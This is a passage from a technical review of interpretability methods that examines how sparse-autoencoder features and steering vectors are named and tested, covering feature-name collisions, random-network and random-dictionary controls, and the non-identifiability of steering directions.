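Explainers often see only the passages on which a feature is most active, and the name these suggest can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each set suggests a clear name for the neuron, but the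 three names are unrelated.

The researchers examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly, mixed with random sets of sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets, against 14% of the random sets. But a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections of text. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did.

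BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one small neighbourhood of their region and resemble one another, but this doesn't show that the direction represents what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a name on several datasets. They did find some directions along which the frequency of certain words changed steadily in more than one dataset.

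These were neurons and random directions. SAE features are supposed to be cleaner, but their names can still fail to fit weak activations. Templeton and colleagues report that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature also fires weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, an estimate read by eye from a graph. Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations influence the model most, so the name covers the activations that matter. Including a range in the name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge, when strongly active", could settle the disagreement.

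Paulo and colleagues compared names written from a feature's strongest examples with names written from examples across its whole range of activations. Names from the strongest examples were shorter, more specific and better at ruling out passages where the feature did not fire, but they missed more of the weak firings. Names from the whole range covered more firings but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that uses only the strongest passages would not show that names from the strongest examples miss weak firings, because the names would be written and scored using the same part of the range.

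Sometimes no single name is right because the feature has several meanings. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed names, has a category for features that fire on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. In such cases the problem is in the SAE, and a better explainer would only produce a wrong name that reads more fluently. *DECODE* runs three explainers on each feature and reports that different explainers often contradict each other. A contradiction is a warning sign, but several explainers can produce the same wrong name if they are all given the same unrepresentative examples.

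### Names that don't predict effects

A name can describe perfectly when a feature fires and still be wrong about what the feature does. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping neuron values between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If some neurons represent the year, copying their values from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

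They ran such tests with numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, swapping larger and larger groups of neurons chosen by their names, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by name changed the answer about as often as random ones, though those with names related to numbers did somewhat better. The neurons chosen by activation did much better than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the combined effect of all the layer's neurons.

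Networks spread concepts over many neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer. This may explain part of the failure, but not all of it, because the same layers contained neurons with strong effects and using the names had not located them. Someone who used the names to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random.

Some SAE features are easier to name by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because it fires wherever such words are likely to come next, and those contexts have no simple description. Across features, they found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score would also discard some with clear effects. But the researchers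 at Anthropic named the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature from its inputs alone, and that name also predicted what happened when they amplified it. An analyst should therefore test a feature's inputs and effects separately, and may need two names for it.

### One name for 101 features

The tests above check whether a name fits a feature, but not how many other features it fits equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls a name shared by several features a collision, which the psychologists would call a jingle. McCann counted collisions among SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had named by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a study of the features that models use in particular tasks.

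| | |
|---|---|
| Features | 722 |
| Different names | 235 |
| Features that share their name with another | 593 (82%) |
| Features that share their name with at least nine others | 291 (40%) |
| Features named "plural nouns" | 101 (14%) |
| Information needed to single out a feature | 9.50 bits |
| Information that the name provides | 6.65 bits |
| Ambiguity left | 2.85 bits |

(The paper gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other. These add up to 747, and the single duplicate that McCann mentions doesn't account for the difference.)

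A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Singling out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a name, someone who knows the name still needs log₂ n bits to identify the feature. The ambiguity is the average of this number over all features. For example, if two of four features are named "dog" and the others "cat" and "fish", one more bit is needed to identify each "dog" feature and none for the others, so the ambiguity is 0.5 bits. The ambiguity in McCann's data, 2.85 bits, is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The name "plural nouns" alone contributes 0.93 bits.

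Most features share their name with many others, although most names apply to only one feature. The average of 3.07 features per name therefore understates how common sharing is. By McCann's counts, a feature picked at random shares its name with about 21 others.

The experts added notes to some features, recording differences that the short names left out. Among the features named "plural nouns", one has a note that mentions algebra, another scientific texts, and others have notes that mention several languages or the prediction of "are" and "were". Altogether, 70 of the 722 features have notes, and 39 of the notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except".

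McCann also proves that any detection-style score must be the same for two features that share a name and fire on exactly the same test passages. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and real features seldom match so exactly. When they don't, precision captures part of the problem. If five features share a name and each fires on a different fifth of the tokens the name describes, the name's precision is 20% for each. Collisions between features that usually fire together are harder to detect, because the shared name can have high precision and high recall for all of them.

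### Are the collisions real?

McCann counts features in different layers as colliding if they have the same name. But a language model passes information from layer to layer, so one would expect to find a plural-noun feature in many layers. Of the 106 names that McCann found more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann grants that some repetition may be harmless, but argues that features in different layers are distinct parts of the model, because each feature belongs to one layer.

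A fairer test would measure how much ambiguity remains when both the name and the location are known. McCann lists the number of locations, meaning combinations of layer and component, for the 15 most common names. The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 locations, an average of between five and six per location. Ten features named "she" are all in one location, as are nine named "he". If these counts are accurate, the 15 names leave at least 0.84 bits of ambiguity even when the location is known. Much of the 2.85 bits may therefore come from names repeating across locations, but a good part does not.

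The selection of features also matters. *Sparse Feature Circuits* studied, among other things, how models make verbs agree with their subjects and how they classify biographies in a dataset called Bias in Bios. For its interpretability ratings, it used the 30 features with the largest effect on each of these tasks. If it chose the features to name in a similar way, the collection is far from a random sample of what the models represent. The names suggest it did, since the 15 most common all concern either singular and plural or gender. McCann also says the Gemma features collide more often largely because more of them come from the same conceptual region.

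The 82% figure therefore can't be applied to SAE features in general. A random sample wouldn't give a general figure either, because it would miss most collisions. If a dictionary of 72,200 features contained ten named "she", a random sample of 722 would usually include none of them, and almost never two. McCann's collection is more informative about work on a single task, where the relevant features are closely related and a short name is least likely to distinguish them.

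McCann expects names written by language models to collide even more, but did not test this. The experts' names average three words, and 73% have three words or fewer. One name in Paulo and colleagues' work has twenty. Names that long will rarely be identical even when they mean the same thing, so counting identical names would miss most collisions among them. It already misses some among the experts' names, such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases).

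### Discrimination scoring

McCann proposes a test that compares a feature with its closest rivals. For a feature f with a given name:

1. Find the k features that fire most often on the same texts as f. The measure is the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each rival g, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, f but not g fires on one text, and g but not f fires on the other.
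3. Ask a language model how likely f is to fire on each text, given only its name.
4. Report the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher probability.

Suppose f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in biology. One pair might be "the roots of the polynomials" and "the cells of the leaves". The name "plural nouns" fits both, so the model can only guess, and the expected score is 0.5. With the name "plural nouns in algebra", the score should approach 1. With k = 8 and m = 4, the test takes 64 judgements for each feature.

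The score depends on the choice of rivals, as McCann acknowledges. It also has no value for features that always fire together, like the two versions of "labrador" in the identity from Peng and colleagues, because no text activates only one of them. Telling such features apart would require comparing their directions or effects.

McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same name. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to 0.009. This penalises harmless repetition across layers as much as real confusion, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding a pointless word to each name. McCann describes both measures but reports no results for either, so it is still unclear how well automated names can distinguish neighbouring features.

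### Better automated names

Recent pipelines use more evidence to write names. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), He, Zhao and colleagues trained the explainer on feedback from the network. The explainer receives a feature's direction and proposes several names. A language model writes texts to fit each name, and the name's score is the strongest activation that any of these texts produces. Training then favours names with high scores over plausible names that score lower.

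They compared the results with names from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default name mentioned coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the feature. The new name described the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from it activated the feature at 135.5, above the previously recorded maximum of 80.6.

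The table gives scores for one layer of this model. "Generation" tests whether someone can use the name to write text that activates the feature, "input" whether the name picks out activating text, and "output" whether it describes the feature's effects.

| Source of the name | Generation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Neuronpedia, with GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
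| Neuronpedia, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Switching to a stronger explainer had already brought most of the improvement in the first two columns. The first column also measures something close to what He and colleagues trained for. Since one successful text is enough for a high training score, the training may encourage names that list many details. The Dart name mentions a language, a library, a file, a class and two other concepts. The text that activated the feature contained all of them, so it is unclear which ones the feature responds to. The gain in the output score is more persuasive, because the training didn't reward names for describing effects.

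In *From Input to Output* (2026), an agent writes three descriptions of each feature: when it fires, what it does to the output, and how the two fit together. Two researchers judged whether the descriptions of 40 features were plausible. The verdict from the agent's own score matched one researcher's on 38 features and the other's on 37, so the score can stand in for an expert's impression. But plausibility doesn't single out one name, since all three names for BERT's neuron 221 were plausible.

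*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors of AI-written text that base their decisions on named features, so that a teacher or reviewer can see the reasons for a verdict. A language model writes each name from ten documents that cover the full range of the feature's activation. It then reads 50 documents and predicts which part of that range each one falls in. The researchers keep a feature only if the predictions correlate with the correct answers at 0.7 or more.

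In one version, dropping the other features hardly affected performance on new texts. The probability that the detector ranks a random AI-written text above a random human one fell from 95.9% to 95.3%. Predicting how strongly a feature activates is a harder test than predicting whether it activates, and it covers weak activations as well as strong ones. However, this test still scores one feature at a time, so two features with the same name could both pass even if one counts as evidence of AI writing and the other as evidence against it. An auditor who reads only the names could not tell which feature had influenced the verdict.

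## Testing names against random networks and random dictionaries

A good naming score shows that a name predicts when a feature fires, but the feature might exist even if the network had learned nothing. To check this, researchers run the same pipeline on a system that has learned nothing relevant, such as a network with random weights. If the names score equally well there, the score can't be evidence that the trained network learned the named concepts. The names may still be accurate, since a random network can have a feature that fires only on the word "small", and "the word *small*" would be a correct name for it.

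What a control rules out depends on what it randomises:

| Control | What it destroys | What an equally good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Everything the network learned | The text and the architecture are enough to produce such names |
| Random weights, but trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) | Everything learned after the embeddings | The names may only reflect the embeddings |
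| Random dictionary on a trained network | What the SAE learned | The score gives no reason to trust the SAE's choice of directions |
| Activations shuffled among texts | The link between activations and text | The naming or scoring step is faulty |
| Shuffled word order | Grammar | The feature responds to words, whatever their order |
| Rotated activations | The role of individual neurons | The neurons are no easier to name than other directions |

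Rotation is a fair control for the names of neurons because it mixes the neurons together. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison when they found patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons. But rotation can't test the names of an SAE's features. If a dictionary D fits the activations, then after a rotation R the dictionary RD fits the rotated activations equally well, with the same codes and therefore the same names.

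*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) shuffled the words of its test sentences and found that mostly the same SAE features still marked each language. "French words" would therefore be a safer name for such a feature than "French grammar".

### Names from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each model with three random versions. One had the weights from before training, one had Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and one had the same kind of noise but kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so its activations had no consistent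 relation to the text.

Llama 3.1 70B was used to name 100 features from each SAE and to do the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with fresh random vectors scored near chance. Fuzzing can therefore detect that a name doesn't fit the text, but not that the network learned nothing. The random networks did score lower in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in one-layer models. The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active atoms reconstructed the activations much worse, but their names scored about the same.

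A random network can produce nameable features because each token always enters it as the same vector. If these vectors are sparse sums of atoms, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code with different atoms, so an SAE can still find it. Real networks also have nonlinear layers, but in toy experiments, small random networks with such layers kept the data sparse or made them sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

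In the random versions of the largest model, one feature fired on "small", another on "tasks", and a third on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described the "Stark" feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A language model asked for a concept may therefore supply one even when a feature fires on a single token.

Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network but stayed low in the random networks. High entropy alone isn't enough, since features in the control with fresh random vectors also fired on many different tokens, with no pattern that a name could describe. Only the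 trained network had features with both high entropy and a high naming score. A "plural nouns" feature that fires on hundreds of different nouns is therefore better evidence of learning than a "small" feature, provided that the random network with trained embeddings lacks it.

Other pipelines pass this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE. None of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75 in random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random copy of Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search found one feature in total across the three random networks, and it fired on unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". Each pipeline needs its own control because pipelines differ so much.

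### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the right number of atoms and sparsity, and counted a true feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

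| | All features equally common | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Variance explained by these three | About 67% | 71% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, yet it explained about two thirds of the variance, a level that an analyst with real activations might well accept. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the true atoms, so the other SAEs failed because of how they search, not because the problem had no unique answer. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK does better because its strict limit on active atoms allows fewer alternative solutions.

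The long-tailed results look worse than they are, because all four SAEs recovered mainly the common features, and most of the features TopK missed are rarely active. The features' probabilities of being active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%.

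These data had independent features. TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active atoms, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the others. A trained dictionary can also be much closer to the true features than a random one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a TopK dictionary as the starting point for a slower learning algorithm on synthetic data. Its recovery score started at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94.

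### How random is a random dictionary?

On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder.** The atoms are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when each feature fires are random. Only the threshold and the atoms learn.
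- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The atoms start out random and may move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

They report that these baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability score is how accurately GPT-4o-mini distinguishes passages that activate a feature from an equal number of passages that don't. Probing picks the one feature that best separates texts with a given concept from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. Editing transfers feature values between prompts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

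But no single baseline achieved all three scores. Those for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the strictly frozen decoder, with random atoms drawn to match the covariance of the activations. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 atoms and about 160 active features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
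|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen atoms are only partly random. An atom of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to point straight at a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but an atom can partly represent a concept without pointing straight at it. If the whole perpendicular part lies along the concept's direction, the atom's cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6, about thirty times the typical value for random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions.

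Tightening the limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95 keeps the perpendicular part to a length of at most 0.31, but lowers the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. A little freedom to adjust the atoms is therefore enough for most of the editing score. A strictly random dictionary, with completely frozen atoms drawn from the same distribution, does clearly worse, scoring 0.56.

The scale of the editing score also makes the difference between frozen and trained SAEs look smaller. The score averages two measures, whether the target attribute changed and whether the other attributes stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and was no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 in editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. On Gemma, the SAE with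 a frozen decoder gains about a quarter as much over 0.5 as the trained SAE does, and the one with a frozen encoder gains about two thirds as much.

For names, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because a name describes when a feature fires. In the other two baselines, the encoder can learn to fire on a real concept even if the atom it controls is random. With a frozen BatchTopK encoder, roughly 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The score separates the two on average, but a score of 0.7 for a single feature is weak evidence that the SAE learned it. Because the underlying network was trained, even a random direction can pick up something the network learned.

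Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE did significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the two are equal. It is therefore too strong to say that the strictly frozen baselines match the trained SAE, though their scores are still uncomfortably high. One reason may be the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, and probing selects the best one.

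Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap for each metric. A learned dictionary can do better than a random baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), researchers replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one, having decided in advance what result would make them withdraw their claim. They found that the SAE's performance was due to its learned features. But their control wasn't perfectly matched. Both encoders had about 125 active features on average, but the random one had a median of only 50, and 11% of its features never fired on the sample used to calibrate it.

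### Turning a baseline into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. Applied to names, they look like this:

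| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The name rests on ten unrepresentative passages, or on one seed | More passages and seeds, and a correction for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | An analyst looks for a single "Tuesday" direction when the days lie on a circle | Report how poorly even the best explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability | "Honesty" and "plain style" fit equally well | Inputs or interventions that separate them |
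| Mismatch between measure and claim | An analyst cites a fuzzing score as evidence that the network learned a concept | A control in which the network learned nothing |

To test a finding, one applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture but random weights. If r of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks scores as high, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The features must also be selected in the same way. If each of 100 features has an independent 5% chance of reaching a given score by luck, at least one will reach it 99.4% of the time. An analyst who presents the best of 100 names must therefore compare it with the best of 100 from each random network.

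The researchers tried the test on linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The test measures what the trained network adds, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. In Pythia-160M, for example, the embeddings of place names already accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the last trained layers did clearly better than random ones.

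More than one explanation can pass the test. The paper gives a network with two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone leaves the output unchanged, so "A carries the signal" and "B carries the signal" fit equally well. They are also equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the explanation that only B matters. Doing the same to B refutes the other, leaving only the explanation that includes both nodes.

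If the names "honesty" and "plain style" fit a feature equally well, both can pass a test against random networks, and adding more random networks gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Checking features against annotated concepts

Human annotations let researchers test a feature against concepts chosen in advance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes (the CUB dataset) and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them (COCO). They trained SAEs on the vision models CLIP and DINOv2 and developed two measures.

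The MATCHScore pairs each annotated concept with the features whose firing fits it best, and averages their F1 scores. One version combines up to three features and counts the concept as present if any of them fires. This can recover "dog" from "labrador" and "other dogs", but not "striped belly" from "stripes" and "belly", because the combination would fire on any stripes or any belly. Klotz and colleagues nevertheless use a split of the second kind to motivate the method.

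The TAPAScore tests whether the matched features respond when the concept changes. An image generator edits a photograph so that, for example, a bird's solid belly becomes striped and everything else stays the same. Each pair of original and edited photographs gets one point if a "striped" feature switches on and another if a "solid" feature switches off. The score for bird photographs is the average over all the pairs, so features that don't respond to the edits score 0. The edits aren't perfect, and in a blind recheck annotators rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter.

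Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations:

| Metric | What it measures | Does it separate trained from untrained SAEs? |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Fit between features and annotated concepts | Yes |
| TAPAScore | Response of matched features to edits | Yes, with untrained SAEs near zero |
| MonoSemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Hardly |
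| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well features predict concepts | On COCO, but not on CUB |
| CKNNA | Whether neighbouring inputs remain neighbours in the SAE's code | No, the untrained SAE scores higher |

Random projections tend to preserve distances, which may explain the last result. The result also shows why a metric needs this check before anyone uses it to support a name. However, the control randomises only the SAE, so it doesn't test whether CLIP had to learn the concepts.

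Even the MATCHScore needs a correction, because an untrained SAE scores higher the more features it has. A larger dictionary offers more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE when comparing sizes. After this correction, TopK SAEs on the bird photographs still matched the annotations better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A "striped belly" feature in a large dictionary might therefore fit the annotations well because striped bellies tend to occur with some other trait, but not respond when only the belly changes.

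Annotations limit both measures, since a feature can match only labeled concepts. A feature without a match may be meaningless, or it may represent something the annotators left out.

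## Steering directions: what a change in behaviour shows

Steering changes a network's activations directly, rather than its input as editing a photograph does, and the researcher then looks at the output. If adding a direction named "honesty" makes a model answer more honestly, the result supports the name but does not establish it, because many different directions may produce the same behaviour, and one direction may produce several behaviours at once.

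### From contrasting prompts to a direction

To build a steering vector, researchers usually write pairs of prompts, one calling for a trait and one for its opposite. They run the model on both, record the activations h at one layer, typically at the last token, and average the differences over the n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

While the model generates text, they replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

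The pairs are a weak form of labelling. Somebody decides which prompt in each pair is the formal one, without rating how formal either is, so the vector has a name before it is computed, whereas an SAE atom is named afterwards. The contrast also fixes the vector's sign, but it doesn't control for other differences between the prompts. To extract a formality vector, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, paired a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. These prompts also differ in medium and reader. If most pairs differed in these ways, "email" or "writing to colleagues" would fit the vector as well as "formality".

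Averaging can also hide inconsistency among the pairs' differences. Differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that average. For differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the similarity is only 0.71. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that this similarity, averaged over the pairs, predicts how well the vector steers. It attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistency in the differences' direction rather than their size. The similarity is easy to compute, and a low value can indicate that a trait has no single direction, but a high value can't confirm a name, since pairs that all contrast an email with a text message would also have consistent differences.

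### Different vectors, same output

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour cannot identify a steering vector even when steering works. For small changes, the effect on the output is roughly linear:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here o is the list of logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. All such directions v₀ make up the null space of J.

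For example, suppose a network has three activations and two logits, where the first logit depends only on the first activation and the second only on the second. The steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) then change the logits identically, although they are almost at right angles. With d activations and a Jacobian of rank r, the equivalence class of a steering vector has d − r dimensions.

The researchers tested the argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector at a middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. Automatic classifiers scored how strongly the generated text showed the trait. The researchers compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the mean scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated two vectors as equivalent if the value was below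 0.2.

Adding a random vector at right angles to v gave an average d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In a second test, Venkatesh and Kurapath replaced v with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but d stayed at or below 0.25. They conclude that behaviour alone doesn't justify claiming that a vector represents a concept.

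### How much of the space is really inert?

The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may change the output on another. If only the third activation has no effect on one prompt, and only the second has no effect on another, each Jacobian has a null space but no direction is in both. Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition requires equivalent vectors to give the same output on every prompt. They argue that the model's weights give all prompts a common null space, but they didn't measure one. The dimensions of J don't guarantee one either. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens and only a few thousand activations per layer, so the rank of J can equal the number of activations, in which case no direction is in its null space.

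Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate that 86% to 94% of the space is inert comes from a different matrix, the covariance of the activations over 200 prompts. This matrix shows the directions in which activations vary, not those that affect the output. Its rank is also at most 199 because it is computed from 200 prompts, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have seemed inert whatever the network was doing. The published figure for Llama, 94.3%, is below this minimum, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. A rank of 57 leaves 94.3% of 1,000 dimensions, but 98.6% of 4,096. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two matrices have the same null space.

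Their measurements of the logits are direct evidence against inertness. For these they added orthogonal vectors as long as v itself and computed how far the logits moved. The table shows four of the ten cases:

| | From no steering to v | From v to v plus an orthogonal vector | From v to a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 165.91 |
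| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 | 144.28 |

Across the ten cases, the orthogonal vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. If they had no effect, the second column would be close to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath take the smaller distances in the second column than in the third as evidence of equivalence. But replacing v with a random vector of the same length moves the activations √2 times as far as adding an orthogonal one, so if every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio of the second column to the third would be 1/√2, or 0.71. In Qwen the ratio is between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama it is lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is expected if v has a larger effect than a random direction, because replacing v also removes that effect.

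The tests on generated text have other weaknesses. Their main perturbations had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector would turn it by only 6°, so similar behaviour would be expected. If steering hardly changed the scores, any two vectors would seem equivalent, and the main comparisons can't rule this out because they include no scores for unsteered text. A separate test varies α from 0 to 3, which includes unsteered text, but the analysis compares the two steered curves with each other and doesn't state how far either moved from its starting point.

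This may explain the most striking result, that the two Llama sentiment vectors have a cosine of −0.54 and a d of 0.19. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and the paper doesn't say how the researchers chose it. In another test, on prompts like those used for extraction, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but noise should make d smaller, because its denominator is the spread of the scores.

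The algebra still holds for any direction that has no effect on any prompt. A more modest argument doesn't assume a null space. A formality classifier gives each text a single score, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, many vectors raise that score equally while changing the text in other ways. Measuring only formality can't distinguish these vectors, though more measurements could.

### One vector, several concepts

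Steering gives better evidence for a feature's name if the researcher also checks which other concepts change. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* why side effects are likely when a method recovers concepts only up to a linear map. Let activations be z = Ac, where c lists the amounts of the concepts and the columns of A are their directions. Such a method returns AL instead of A, for some unknown invertible matrix L. Each column of AL can mix all the concept directions, so adding it to the activations can change every concept. If a column is 0.7 times the "honesty" direction plus 0.7 times the "politeness" direction, adding it makes the model both more honest and more polite.

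Pairs of texts that differ in a single known concept would show how concepts are mixed in the activations, but such pairs are hard to collect. A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) instead uses pairs that may differ in several unlabelled concepts. It subtracts one text's activation vector from the other's, which cancels out what the texts share, and learns to reconstruct the difference from as few directions as possible.

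Suppose that language, gender and tense can vary, and that every pair changes exactly two of them. No pair isolates a concept, but sparsity can still rule out mixtures. Consider a rival description whose first coordinate is the change in language plus the change in gender, while the other two coordinates are correct:

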